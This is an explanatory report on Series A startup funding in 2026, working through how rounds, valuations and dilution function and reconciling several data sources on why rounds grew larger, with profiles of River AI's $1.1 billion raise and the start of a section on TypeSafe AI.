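# Series A funding in 2026: larger rounds for about the same number of startups

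## What a Series A is and what Fortune reported

A startup that needs more money than its sales bring in usually sells new shares to investors. It does this in several funding rounds, each meant to fund enough progress to justify the next. The first substantial round is the seed round. The Series A normally follows, then the Series B, the Series C and so on, until the company lists on a stock market, sells itself to a larger company or fails.

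Investors pay in instalments because they know so little at the start. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that it can be virtually impossible to tell whether a new technology or product will succeed until somebody has invested in it. An investor who has paid for only one stage can stop funding the company after a disappointing result. Founders also benefit from selling shares gradually, because the shares sell for more once the company has customers rather than only a plan.

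### The rounds and the investors

Seed money tends to come from friends and family, small early-stage funds, and angel investors, who are wealthy individuals investing their own money. A glossary for founders from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), lists product development and market research as typical uses of the money. Founders and investors often don't set a value for the company at this stage. Instead, the investors take a convertible note, which is a loan that turns into shares at a later round, or a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which promises future shares but isn't a loan. The Series A is therefore frequently the first time the two sides have to agree on what the whole company is worth.

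According to the SEC, a Series A commonly funds a company that has an initial customer base and a proof of concept. A Series B pays for scaling up production and finding more customers, and a Series C often prepares the company for a stock-market listing. The letter refers to the class of shares being sold. Founders and employees hold common stock, while Series A investors buy a new class of preferred stock, which carries extra rights.

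None of this is binding. The SEC's guide for founders, *I’ve raised early-stage capital. What comes next?*, explains that federal securities law does not distinguish between rounds by name. Whatever a company calls the sale, it must either register the offering with the SEC or fit it within an exemption, most commonly Rule 506(b) of Regulation D. A company with no product can therefore call its first billion dollars a Series A, and a company with millions in revenue can call its latest round a seed. Counts of Series A rounds depend largely on how founders use the label, which can change from one year to the next.

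Most Series A investors are venture capital funds. A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, often institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, which leave the choice of companies to the firm. The firm charges a yearly fee, such as 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of the profits, often around 20%. The fund makes those profits only when one of its companies goes public or is sold, so funds typically last ten years or more. Some firms invest at only one stage, while others run multistage funds, which invest at every stage from seed to just before a company goes public and matter a good deal to the events of 2026.

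### Prices, stakes and dilution

Suppose a startup raises $15 million at a pre-money valuation of $45 million. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company just before the new money arrives. Adding the $15 million gives a post-money valuation of $60 million, so the new investors own 15/60, or 25%, of the company.

The share price determines how many new shares the investors get. If the company had 9 million shares before the round, each is worth $45 million divided by 9 million, or $5. The investors' $15 million buys 3 million new shares, bringing the total to 12 million.

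| Owner | Shares | Stake before | Stake after | Value at $5 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 6.3 million | 70% | 52.5% | $31.5 million |
| Seed investors | 1.8 million | 20% | 15% | $9 million |
| Employees | 0.9 million | 10% | 7.5% | $4.5 million |
| Series A investors | 3 million | – | 25% | $15 million |

Each earlier shareholder now owns three quarters of the percentage they had before the round, a reduction called dilution. The founders' 6.3 million shares are worth $31.5 million at the round's price both before and after the investment, so the founders are no poorer on paper. But they have given up part of whatever the company later earns or sells for, along with some control, since Series A investors may ask for one or more board seats.

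The word "pre-money" matters in a negotiation because if the two sides had meant $45 million post-money, the same $15 million would have bought a third of the company instead of a quarter. Shares set aside for future employees also affect the price. Warren (2024), in *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations*, points out that investors usually want the company to set aside more of these shares, which normally count among the shares existing before the round. Warren writes for Carta, whose software startups use to keep track of who owns what. If the company in the example adds a million such shares, the $45 million is spread over 10 million shares and the price falls to $4.50. The new investors still get 25%, but the existing owners together hold 67.5% instead of 75%.

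Preferred stockholders also typically have a liquidation preference, the right to take their money out before common stockholders if the company is sold. If the preference equals the original investment, a sale of the example company for only $20 million would give the Series A investors $15 million and leave at most $5 million for everyone else. Shares in a company valued at $60 million are therefore not all equally safe. As Warren puts it, a valuation expresses how much investors will pay for a given percentage of the company, and reflects their view of its prospects. It is not an appraisal, and it can go up without any change in the business when several funds want the same deal.

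The example would have been ordinary in early 2026, at least outside AI. *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) put the median pre-money valuation at Series A at $62 million in the first quarter, with medians of $78 million for AI companies and $42.4 million for the rest. The median AI company sold a 21.3% stake in the round. These figures come from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. In a billion-dollar Series A, an investor who pays $1 billion for a stake of roughly that size, say 25%, is valuing the company at $4 billion, at a stage when startups traditionally had their first customers.

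Investors use the step-up to compare one round with the round before it. Stout, an advisory firm, calculates it as the new round's pre-money valuation divided by the previous round's post-money valuation. If the example company had been worth $20 million after its seed round, its step-up would be 45 divided by 20, or 2.25, close to the median of 2.2 that Stanford and colleagues found for Series A rounds in the first quarter. If the company issued no other shares in between, the step-up is also the paper gain on each seed share. Walker (2025), in *Seed to Series A Valuation Step-Up Is About 2.5x*, instead divided post-money by post-money for startups using Carta. That method gives the example company a step-up of 3.0, because it counts the $15 million of new cash as growth. Step-ups from Carta and PitchBook are therefore not directly comparable.

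Investors at this stage often judge a software company by its annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the amount it would earn from subscriptions or contracts in a year at its current pace. A company billing $100,000 a month in subscriptions has an ARR of $1.2 million, even if it started last month.

The average size of a round can be the mean, which is the total raised divided by the number of rounds, or the median, which is the size of the middle round when they are ranked by size. The two can be far apart in venture capital. If nine startups raise $15 million each and one raises $1 billion, the mean is $113.5 million and the median is $15 million. Very large rounds are still rare. In *Fortune Got It Wrong 100M Seed Rounds Are Not Normal*, a rebuttal of an earlier Fortune headline about rounds above $100 million, Carta found that only 2.5% of Series A rounds over the previous year reached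 that size.

### The Fortune report

On 19 November 2026, Fortune's deals newsletter, Term Sheet, led with the state of the Series A. Chittum (2026), in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*, reported that US startups had raised $42 billion in Series A funding in the year through October, 60% more than a year earlier. That implies about $26 billion for the same months of 2025. Chittum's data are from Crunchbase, which maintains a database of startups and their funding.

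From 2023 through 2025, startups closed an average of 1,200 Series A rounds a year, counting only rounds of $1 million or more, and Chittum says 2026 is holding to that trend, give or take 100. But the total amount raised rose every year, and the total so far in 2026 is almost double that of 2023.

Chittum's figure of about 1,200 rounds could be a projection for all of 2026 or the number startups had already closed by the end of October. If it only runs to October, the full year would come out nearer 1,440, a rise of a fifth, though dollars would still have grown far faster than rounds. The full-year reading is much more likely, because Chittum's point is that the number of deals has not kept pace with their size.

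At a pace of 1,200 rounds a year, ten months would contain about 1,000 rounds, so $42 billion works out to a mean of $42 million. At the same pace in 2025, the mean would have been about $26 million. The mean could have risen this much because ordinary rounds grew or because a few startups raised enormous ones, and the difference would matter a lot to a founder looking for $15 million. Chittum's examples are enormous rounds. TypeSafe AI, an AI infrastructure startup, raised $870 million in October, and the AI research lab Mirendil raised $1 billion in November, too late to be included in the $42 billion.

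Chittum asked Roseanne Wincek, a co-founder of the early-stage venture firm Renegade Partners, about the causes. Wincek started the firm in 2020 after working at IVP and Canaan Partners, according to a conference biography, HumanX's *Roseanne Wincek*. She told Chittum that a Series A of $25 million to $50 million is "not that high" today, but would have been a large Series C or D when she started in venture. In 1999, according to Kerr and colleagues, Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google, for a total of $25 million, the bottom of Wincek's range.

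She gave four explanations:

- Investors have more capital than ever, especially the multistage firms that now join earlier rounds, for which the difference between a $10 million cheque and a $50 million one is trivial.
- Startups cost more to run, because talent in San Francisco is expensive and because demand from AI has driven up the price of compute, the processing power that companies rent or buy to train and run their models.
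- The bar is higher, in that $1 million of ARR used to be enough for a Series A and is now roughly what a founder needs for "a decent seed".
- Founders with famous former employers are an exception, and some of them raise very large rounds with a slide deck "and nothing else".

Chittum also cites a cost figure from the research firm Gartner, which reported in October that data-centre demand had more than doubled the price of memory in twelve months. Mirendil and TypeSafe AI are again the examples of the exception. Their founders came from companies such as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

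These are one investor's impressions, and Wincek's firm presumably competes for deals with the multistage funds she describes. Plentiful capital and expensive compute are reasons for a given company to raise a larger round, while a higher bar changes which companies raise a Series A. If startups now reach the Series A with the revenue they once had at the Series B, some of the growth in Series A funding comes from older companies raising what would once have been a later round. The higher bar would also help explain why so much extra money has not produced more rounds. But the exception for well-known founders fits badly with the idea that investors have simply become more demanding.

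According to Fortune's headline, founders "aren't getting more chances". The number of rounds is steady, so about as many startups raise a Series A as before. Showing that founders are getting fewer chances would take separate evidence, because each startup's odds also depend on how many others are trying. To use invented numbers, with 1,200 rounds, each startup would have a 30% chance if 4,000 were trying and a 20% chance if 6,000 were. Crunchbase's figures, as Chittum reports them, cover only the startups that succeeded.

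Walker (2026) wrote in July, in *Rising Valuations but Fewer Startup Rounds in 2026*, that startups were completing fewer early-stage rounds even as median valuations at seed and Series A reached record highs. In earlier booms, Walker noted, the number of rounds had risen along with valuations. Walker's account does not necessarily contradict Crunchbase's steady count, since Walker was describing early-stage venture generally and Crunchbase counts only Series A rounds of at least $1 million. But if the number of Series A rounds is falling, founders have fewer chances to raise one even if they face no new competitors.

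## How much Series A funding grew, and which rounds account for it

The 60% increase that Crunchbase measured is probably about right. Figures from PitchBook and from AlleyWatch, a New York technology news site, are reasonably consistent with it. Carta recorded no growth in the first half of the year, but its figures cover fewer companies and stop four months earlier. By a rough estimate, about half of the increase came from ordinary rounds getting larger and half from a small number of very large ones.

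### The mean round and the median round

A 60% rise to $42 billion means that Series A funding grew by $15.75 billion, from $26.25 billion in the first ten months of 2025. The mean round was about $42 million if Chittum's count of 1,200 rounds, give or take 100, is a pace for the whole year. If it is instead the number already closed by the end of October, the mean could have been as low as $32 million, with 1,300 rounds. (A slower annual pace of 1,100 would put it at $46 million.)

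If the number of rounds was steady, the average round must have grown 60%, as much as total funding did, but if startups closed a fifth more rounds than in the same months of 2025, the average grew by only a third.

Other sources support the steady count and the higher mean. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* quotes a mean Series A of $39.6 million for the first quarter, from the quarterly report by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists 93 Series A rounds worth $3.63 billion, a mean of $39 million. Its *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists 121 rounds worth $5.11 billion, a mean of $42 million. Those two months average 107 rounds, an annual pace of just under 1,300. Adding the $2.97 billion AlleyWatch recorded for September gives $11.7 billion in three months,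 or $3.9 billion a month, compared with Crunchbase's average of $4.2 billion.

AlleyWatch's August report contains some careless errors. It lists River AI's $1.1 billion round both as a Series A and as a late-stage round, and it calls Series A the busiest stage although its own table shows more early-stage deals. But AlleyWatch's agreement with Crunchbase doesn't depend on August alone.

The median Series A round was $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, up 27% from $13.7 million in 2025, according to the latest PitchBook-NVCA figures, cited in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026). A mean of $42 million is 2.4 times that median, and even the low estimate of $32 million is nearly double. The gap between mean and median is proportionally wider at Series A than at Series C. In the first quarter, the mean Series A was twice the median,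 while the mean Series C, at $124.6 million, was 1.7 times the median of $75 million.

PitchBook's median for 2026 fell from $19.6 million in the first quarter to $19.4 million for the first half, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), and then to $17.4 million with the third quarter included. Rounds may have been smaller over the summer, but the median for 2025 also fell between the half-year and third-quarter editions, from $14.0 million to $13.7 million, months after that year had ended. This is probably because small rounds take longer to reach the databases than large ones, which make the news immediately. If so, the median for 2026 will fall further, and 27% slightly overstates how much the typical round grew.

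The medians allow a rough split of the growth. If the number of rounds had stayed the same and every round had been 27% larger than its counterpart in 2025, funding would have risen by 27% of $26.25 billion, or $7.1 billion, which is 45% of the actual growth. The other $8.7 billion must have come from rounds that grew faster than the median, mostly at the top. With the first-half medians, which rose 39%, ordinary rounds would account for $10.1 billion, or 64%. This estimate is crude because it combines PitchBook's medians with Crunchbase's totals and assumes that the median represents everything except the top. I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages, but in both versions ordinary rounds and the largest rounds each account for a large part of the growth.

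Ordinary rounds have grown at later stages too. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, the median Series B rose from $30 million to $40 million and the median Series C from $50 million to $74 million.

Venture funding as a whole is far more concentrated in large rounds than Series A funding is. Megadeals, which are rounds of $100 million or more, accounted for 87.5% of the money in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's $65 billion round was the largest of the second quarter. Rounds below $100 million, across all stages, raised $51.4 billion in the first half, according to PitchBook-NVCA. In 2025 such rounds accounted for 33.1% of a $319.2 billion total, or about $53 billion per half-year, so venture funding outside the megadeals had not grown.

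### The largest Series A rounds

River AI raised $1.1 billion in August, and TypeSafe AI raised $870 million in October. If Crunchbase counts both rounds as Series A, their $1.97 billion makes up about 5% of the $42 billion total and an eighth of the growth. River AI's round is less certain to count because the company announced it under a combined label. Without it, the total would be $40.9 billion and the increase would be 56%. Mirendil raised its $1 billion in November, so that round isn't included in the total or the growth.

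Flapping Airplanes, an AI research lab that isn't one of Chittum's examples, also raised $1 billion from Index Ventures and Lux Capital in October, at a valuation of $6 billion. In January it had raised $180 million from investors including Index, Sequoia Capital and Google Ventures. With Flapping Airplanes included, three companies account for 7% of the total and 19% of the growth.

Several of the other megadeals went to companies that build physical things or the tools to design them. Ricursive Intelligence, which is developing AI to design computer chips, raised $300 million in January (Garfinkle, 2026, *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*). The robotics companies Mind Robotics and Rhoda AI raised $500 million and $450 million in the same week of March. Atlas Atomics raised about $400 million in October for a nuclear reactor.

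| Company | Month in 2026 | Series A | Share of the $15.75 billion growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| River AI | August | $1.1 billion | 7.0% |
| Flapping Airplanes | October | $1 billion | 6.3% |
| TypeSafe AI | October | $870 million | 5.5% |
| Mind Robotics | March | $500 million | 3.2% |
| Rhoda AI | March | $450 million | 2.9% |
| Atlas Atomics | October | $400 million | 2.5% |
| Ricursive Intelligence | January | $300 million | 1.9% |
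| Warp Sciences | October | $215 million | 1.4% |
| Arda | October | $160 million | 1.0% |
| Eka Robotics | October | $150 million | 1.0% |
| Total | | $5.1 billion | 33% |

The ten rounds make up 12% of all Series A funding through October, and about 1% of the companies raised them. The three robotics companies together raised $1.1 billion, as much as River AI.

The ten rounds in the table raised $5.1 billion, which equals a third of the growth but is only a guide to the scale of these rounds. The list has no rounds from February, April to July, or September, so megadeals as a group certainly raised more. But 2025 also had large Series A rounds. If the ten largest that year raised $2 billion, for example, the ten in the table added $3.1 billion to the growth, or about a fifth of it. A proper calculation would subtract the amount raised by all megadeals in 2025 from the amount raised by all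 those in 2026.

Large rounds also make short periods very hard to compare. Agrawal (2026), writing for Qubit Capital, listed nine rounds worth $1.20 billion in *US Series A Weekly Funding Roundup (Mar 10-17, 2026)*. Mind Robotics and Rhoda AI raised $950 million of that, and the other seven companies raised about $250 million. *US Series A Weekly Funding Roundup (Mar 20-27, 2026)* (Agrawal, 2026) also listed nine rounds, but they totalled $304 million, and the largest two were $80 million each. Listed funding therefore fell by three quarters while the number of companies stayed the same. Both lists are far from complete, since a pace of 1,200 rounds a year means about 23 a week.

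Three large rounds also account for October's increase. AlleyWatch reported that Series A funding rose 72% from September, but Flapping Airplanes, TypeSafe AI and Atlas Atomics raised 44% of the money. The other 118 companies raised $2.84 billion, slightly less than all Series A companies had raised in September, and their mean round was $24 million. Without the next three largest rounds, the mean falls to $20 million, not far above PitchBook's median. The top three rounds also raised the annual figure: Crunchbase's increase through October would have been about 51% without them.

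None of these sources gives the share of Series A funding that went to megadeals, rounds of $100 million or more, for the whole year. The closest figure is from January, when Garfinkle reported Crunchbase's calculation that megadeals had taken over 40% of seed and Series A money so far in 2026. The article's headline mistakenly said 40% of rounds, which appears to have prompted Carta's rebuttal that only 2.5% of Series A rounds over the previous year reached $100 million. Both figures could be true, since Crunchbase's is a share of money and Carta's is a share of rounds.

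The 2.5% share of rounds and 40% share of money don't fit the 2026 totals very well. If 2.5% of about 1,000 rounds were megadeals, there were 25 of them. To make up 40% of $42 billion, they would have to average about $670 million, but the ten in the table average $515 million and include the three largest known. So either the share of money fell after January, or more than 2.5% of rounds in 2026 reached $100 million. October's data suggests the second, since at least six of AlleyWatch's 121 rounds (5%) were megadeals, and those six took 55% of the month's Series A money. One month is limited evidence, especially with two rounds of around a billion dollars, but megadeals seem to have become more common as well as larger.

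### Why Carta recorded no growth

The main evidence against a 60% rise comes from Carta. Neville (2026), in *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year*, reported that startups on Carta raised $12.7 billion in Series A rounds in the first half of 2026, the same as in the first half of 2025. Their total funding rose only 4%, from $56.5 billion to $58.7 billion. Funding in Series C and later rounds grew from $23.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while Series B funding fell from $13.5 billion to $10.4 billion and seed funding also fell.

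| Source of the figures | Period in 2026 | Series A money | Series A rounds | Size of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, from Chittum | January to October | $42 billion, up 60% | About 1,000, steady | Mean about $42 million |
| PitchBook, from PitchBook-NVCA | January to June | – | – | Median $19.4 million |
| PitchBook, from Zorz | January to September | – | Roughly flat since early 2025 | Median $17.4 million |
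| AlleyWatch | August | $3.63 billion | 93 | Mean $39 million, median $20 million |
| AlleyWatch | October | $5.11 billion | 121 | Mean $42 million |
| Carta, from Neville | January to June | $12.7 billion, flat | – | – |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from which companies each dataset covers. Carta counts only companies that use its software, and these seem to include few of the largest AI companies. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter was bigger than everything Carta recorded in six months, so Carta's total cannot include it. For the same half-year, PitchBook-NVCA counted $412.7 billion of venture funding, seven times Carta's figure and already more than in all of 2025. AI companies took 86% of that money. Carta's *State of Private Markets* reports an AI share of a little over 60% among companies on Carta in the first quarter. A dataset that misses many of the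 fastest-growing rounds will show less growth, and Carta's shows less for both Series A and venture capital as a whole.

The Series A companies missing from Carta's total are harder to identify. If the total left out Ricursive Intelligence, Mind Robotics and Rhoda AI, adding their $1.25 billion would still leave growth at only 10%.

Reporting delay accounts for some of the remaining gap. Neville published the figures on 8 July, about a week after the half-year ended, and warned that companies would keep recording rounds on their cap tables (the registers of who owns which shares) for weeks. The 2025 figure already included a year of late entries. At least $1.9 billion of the total for the first half of 2025 was added after Carta's *Q3 2025 State of Private Markets*, assuming that the definitions hadn't changed. That report describes the $27.3 billion raised in the third quarter as the highest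 quarterly sum in three years, so the first two quarters could not have exceeded $54.6 billion together at that point. By July 2026 Carta put them at $56.5 billion.

That adds 3 or 4%, beyond whatever had arrived in the first few weeks. For Carta's Series A total to show 60% growth, late entries would have to add another $7.6 billion to the $12.7 billion already recorded, which would be extraordinary.

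The difference in period is also a partial explanation. Seven of the ten rounds in the earlier table came after June, and they raised $3.9 billion that a first-half figure could not include. But PitchBook's data already showed much larger rounds in the first half, with the median up 39% and a first-quarter mean of nearly $40 million. If the number of rounds was flat, Series A funding must have been growing well before River AI or TypeSafe AI raised money. Carta's flat total could also mean that its companies were closing fewer rounds at higher prices. That would fit Walker's account from the same month, although late entries lower both the number of rounds and the dollar total.

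The sources may also record different amounts for the same round. Investors often pay for the largest rounds in instalments, called tranches, and companies sometimes include previously promised money in the amount they announce. For example, PitchBook-NVCA reports that $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion was an earlier commitment. A database that relies on announcements will tend to record the full amount, while a cap table normally shows shares only once the company has issued them. A startup that announces $500 million and receives half of it up front could appear as $500 million in one dataset and $250 million in another. It is unclear how common this is at Series A, but it would make the announced totals higher than the amount startups have actually received.

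In every dataset, the Series A total depends on how rounds are labeled. Two companies in Garfinkle's January article, the AI lab Humans& and the brain-computer interface company Merge Labs, raised $480 million and $252 million in rounds they called seeds. If they had called them Series A rounds, Crunchbase's Series A total would have been $732 million higher and the increase almost 63%. AlleyWatch's list of the ten largest rounds of August includes $400 million for Source Foundry, labeled only "venture". Oratomic, a quantum computing company, raised a $475 million Series B in October, only three months after its Series A. If it had waited and raised everything at once, all of the money would have counted as Series A. Reclassifying a few such rounds changes the growth rate by several percentage points, but it would take a great many to bring it from 60% to close to zero.

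Funding totals depend on which stages are counted, even within one database. Zorz also reports an analysis by the investment firm DataTribe, which used PitchBook data but counted only US rounds from seed to Series E. DataTribe found $187.25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly double the total a year earlier but less than half of what PitchBook-NVCA had counted for all venture rounds in six months. The number of seed to Series E rounds also grew, to about 4,700, but the number of Series A rounds stayed roughly flat, which supports Crunchbase's finding.

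## River AI: $1.1 billion four months after incorporation

River AI raised $1.1 billion, the largest known Series A of 2026 if all of it was a Series A. The company was less than four months old when it announced the funding in August. It sells a service that lets other companies train their own versions of freely downloadable AI models. Its founder, Igor Babuschkin, previously co-founded xAI with Elon Musk.

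### The founder and the money

Babuschkin started out in physics. He said he moved into AI after seeing AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, in *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview published by General Catalyst, River's lead investor. At DeepMind he worked on WaveNet, which generates speech. He also helped develop AlphaCode, the first AI system to perform competitively in a programming contest, according to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B* (2026). He then helped with large training runs at OpenAI around the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and at xAI he worked on the reasoning and coding abilities of its model, Grok.

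Igor Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025, at first to set up a venture firm, according to *River AI raised $1.1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). River incorporated in Nevada on 20 April 2026. Twenty-four days later, Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) reported that he was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion, and was putting in up to $100 million of his own money.

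According to River AI's press release of 11 August, the lead investors were the venture firm General Catalyst and AMP PBC, which supplies computing power and also invests in startups. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD made what River called strategic investments, AMD through its venture arm. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, also took part. The total was $100 million more than the highest figure Forbes had reported. Babuschkin had planned to contribute that same $100 million himself, but River doesn't list him among the investors, so the match may be a coincidence.

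River has not disclosed its valuation. If it was $5 billion post-money, investors bought 22% of the company for $1.1 billion, close to the median of 21.3% for AI companies' Series A rounds in the first quarter. But the pre-money valuation would have been $3.9 billion, 50 times the median for those rounds.

### What River sells

River's first product, the River API, lets customers train open-weight language models further on their own data. River runs the chips, and the customer controls the training from its own program. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers so that anyone can run or change the models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access.

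Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims correctly. The insurer's program sends the model old claims and scores each answer against the correct one. River's service then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle, called reinforcement learning, repeats until the results are good enough. The insurer then saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and uses it through the same service.

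River makes training cheaper with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. One layer of a large model might contain a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. LoRA adds two narrow grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Multiplying them gives a correction the same size as the original grid, but together they contain only 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many as the original. Since the original model never changes, several customers can in principle share one copy of it, each with its own small correction.

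According to River's press release, any enterprise can complete a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes. Babuschkin told General Catalyst only that with a coding agent "we can implement" such a run in that time, which could mean writing the code but not finishing the training. River also advertises savings of "two to four times" relative to closed models.

Customers pay by the token, a short piece of text, to train and use a model. *River AI*, the company's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, gives prices in credits worth one cent each. Storing a checkpoint costs extra, per gigabyte per month. Customers don't have to commit to an amount in advance and can cancel at any time.

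River charges by the token, although Babuschkin objects to people renting AI that way from a few large labs. River's customers do get more control, because they decide how the model changes and could repeat the training elsewhere on the same public weights. That also makes it harder for River to keep them. Babuschkin also intends to train new models, give their weights away and earn money from the tools for customising them.

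There is demand for such tools. Fireworks (2026), which helps companies including Uber and Shopify train and run custom models, announced in July that it had reached $1 billion of ARR. It raised $1.5 billion in a Series D round at a valuation of $17.5 billion. River, a new company, raised almost three quarters as much as this established competitor.

General Catalyst's argument for investing is partly political. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs, which could stop releasing them, and the firm's chief executive, Hemant Taneja, wants American alternatives. Babuschkin expects open models to account for most AI use in four or five years, but he can imagine only governments and large corporations having access to the most capable systems. If he is right about open models, River's competitors would benefit too.

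River probably needed the $1.1 billion for more than its API. Training large models from scratch takes a lot of compute, and SiliconANGLE found a job posting for a custom River processor, which would also be expensive to develop. LeoDex's *AMP PBC Raises $1.3B for GPU Utility Grid to Democratize AI Compute* puts the price of renting a B200, one of Nvidia's AI chips, at up to $4.89 an hour, roughly double the price in January. At that rate, $1.1 billion would rent about 25,700 of them for a year. This fits Wincek's explanation that expensive compute is making rounds larger.

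### A seed round and a Series A together

River's press release gives the amount of the funding but not the stage. Axios (2026) and AMD's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), don't give the stage either. But SiliconANGLE reported, citing the company's announcement, that the money came in a seed round and a Series A. Fenwick, the law firm that represented River in the deal, also describes it as "Seed and Series A funding", so the combined label is almost certainly right. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Fenwick gives the amount of each round.

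AlleyWatch nonetheless counts all $1.1 billion as Series A, while SignalBase, which also tracks funding, calls all of it a seed round. AlleyWatch's entry is also unreliable about River's investors. It lists Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Coatue, none of which appears in the company's announcement.

A startup that hasn't announced its seed round by the time it agrees a Series A can announce the two together. The seed investors may have paid a much lower price. Suppose they put in $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, for 10% of the company, and Series A investors then put in $1 billion at $5 billion post-money, for 20%. The seed investors' stake falls to 8%, so the two groups own 28% between them. If all $1.1 billion had come in at the later price, they would own only 22%. The announced total and valuation therefore aren't enough to work out how much of the company the founder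 has sold.

The label also changes the statistics for each stage. The table recalculates AlleyWatch's August figures three ways, assuming that its Series A total includes River and that its early-stage category includes seed rounds. The split in the middle row is invented.

| Treatment of River's $1.1 billion | Series A total | Mean Series A | Early-stage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Series A, as AlleyWatch has it | $3.63 billion, 93 rounds | $39.0 million | $0.87 billion, 135 rounds |
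| $300 million seed, $800 million Series A | $3.33 billion, 93 rounds | $35.8 million | $1.17 billion, 136 rounds |
| All seed | $2.53 billion, 92 rounds | $27.5 million | $1.97 billion, 136 rounds |

Counting River's round as seed instead of Series A would cut Series A funding for the month by 30% and more than double early-stage funding, without changing how much any startup received. The medians would stay almost the same. Over ten months, the effect on Series A funding would be much smaller, but the effect on seed totals would be larger because ordinary seed rounds are so small.

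Similar companies choose different labels for their rounds. In March, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris startup founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI was close to River in round size, age and probably valuation, but Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) describes the whole amount as seed money. River's round, the largest known Series A of the year, would not have counted as a Series A if River had also labeled it seed funding.

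### Why chipmakers invest in their customers

A strategic investor wants something besides a profit on the shares. Chipmakers want customers, and River will need many AI chips, whether it buys them or rents them from a cloud company. A stake also brings a chipmaker closer to engineers who could make their software run well on its products. This is particularly useful to AMD, which has to persuade developers to support its chips as well as Nvidia's. If open-weight models spread, companies of all kinds will need computing power to run them, so chipmakers would depend less on a few very large buyers.

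River is one of several such investments. Nvidia also invested in AMI, as did the memory chip maker Samsung. The venture arms of Nvidia and Intel joined a $130 million Series A at Prime Intellect, another startup working on open AI.

One objection is that a chipmaker can use these investments to pay for its own sales. Suppose it invests $100 million in a startup, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $30 million to make. The chipmaker reports $100 million of revenue and $70 million of gross profit. Its net outlay is the $30 million it spent making the chips, and it owns shares it bought for $100 million. Investors who see the rising sales may conclude that demand for AI is growing, even though the chipmaker supplied the money. If the startup later fails, the shares become worthless and the sales stop, perhaps after the chipmaker has expanded its factories to meet them.

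This arithmetic assumes that the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, another customer would have paid $100 million for them, so the chipmaker's investment changes who gets them without raising total sales. In that case, the chipmaker has paid the full $100 million for its shares, because it could have kept the cash and sold the chips anyway. The doubling of rental prices since January suggests that AI chips were scarce in 2026.

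Scarcity is only a partial answer, though. If many of the companies bidding for chips are spending investors' money, some of it from chipmakers, those investments help cause the high prices. The better test of real demand is whether the startups' own customers eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips, regardless of who paid for the first batch.

The chipmakers probably had little influence on the price of River's round, since General Catalyst and AMP PBC led it. But AMP, like the chipmakers, could gain a customer in River. According to LeoDex, AMP pools underused AI chips from labs and data centres into a shared network for others to use. River has not disclosed how much each investor contributed or whether it agreed to buy anything from them, so it's impossible to tell how much of the $1.1 billion will go back to the investors.

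Nvidia and AMD have invested in a company whose planned processor could eventually replace some of the chips it would otherwise buy from them. They may see the stake partly as insurance against that, or they may simply doubt that a young company will produce a competitive chip soon.

### What a run rate would show

River AI's press release gives no revenue figure. A company that charges by use can report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If River reported a run rate of $100 million, for example, it would have taken in about $8.3 million in one month, or about $1.9 million if it based the figure on one week.

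Revenue of $8.3 million a month would be a lot for a company that incorporated in April, and good evidence that customers find the service useful. But River bills by use, and training is irregular. A customer might spend heavily for three weeks to produce a model, then pay much less to run it. If $5 million of the month's revenue came from everyday use and $3.3 million from a few large training projects, the run rate would be $100 million, but only $60 million a year would be likely to continue. Similarly, one busy December could get a company to a year-end target without increasing its revenue the following January.

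A run rate also leaves out costs. River has to pay for the chips that produce every token it sells. If it wins customers by charging less than the chips cost, its losses grow with its revenue, and a high run rate would not show whether customers will eventually pay enough to cover that cost.

At a valuation of $5 billion and a run rate of $100 million, River would be worth 50 times its run rate, compared with 17.5 times ARR for Fireworks. At Fireworks' multiple, River would need a run rate of about $286 million to be worth $5 billion.

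## TypeSafe AI: $870 million within weeks of a product launch

TypeSafe AI announced its $870 million Series A on 9 October 2026, 24 days after it launched its first model, Jev. Jev makes decisions for other software and cannot write text. The company was about two years old, and thousands of developers had already tried its product, but Chittum cites TypeSafe as an example of famous founders raising money on the strength of their careers.

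### From the founding to the Series A

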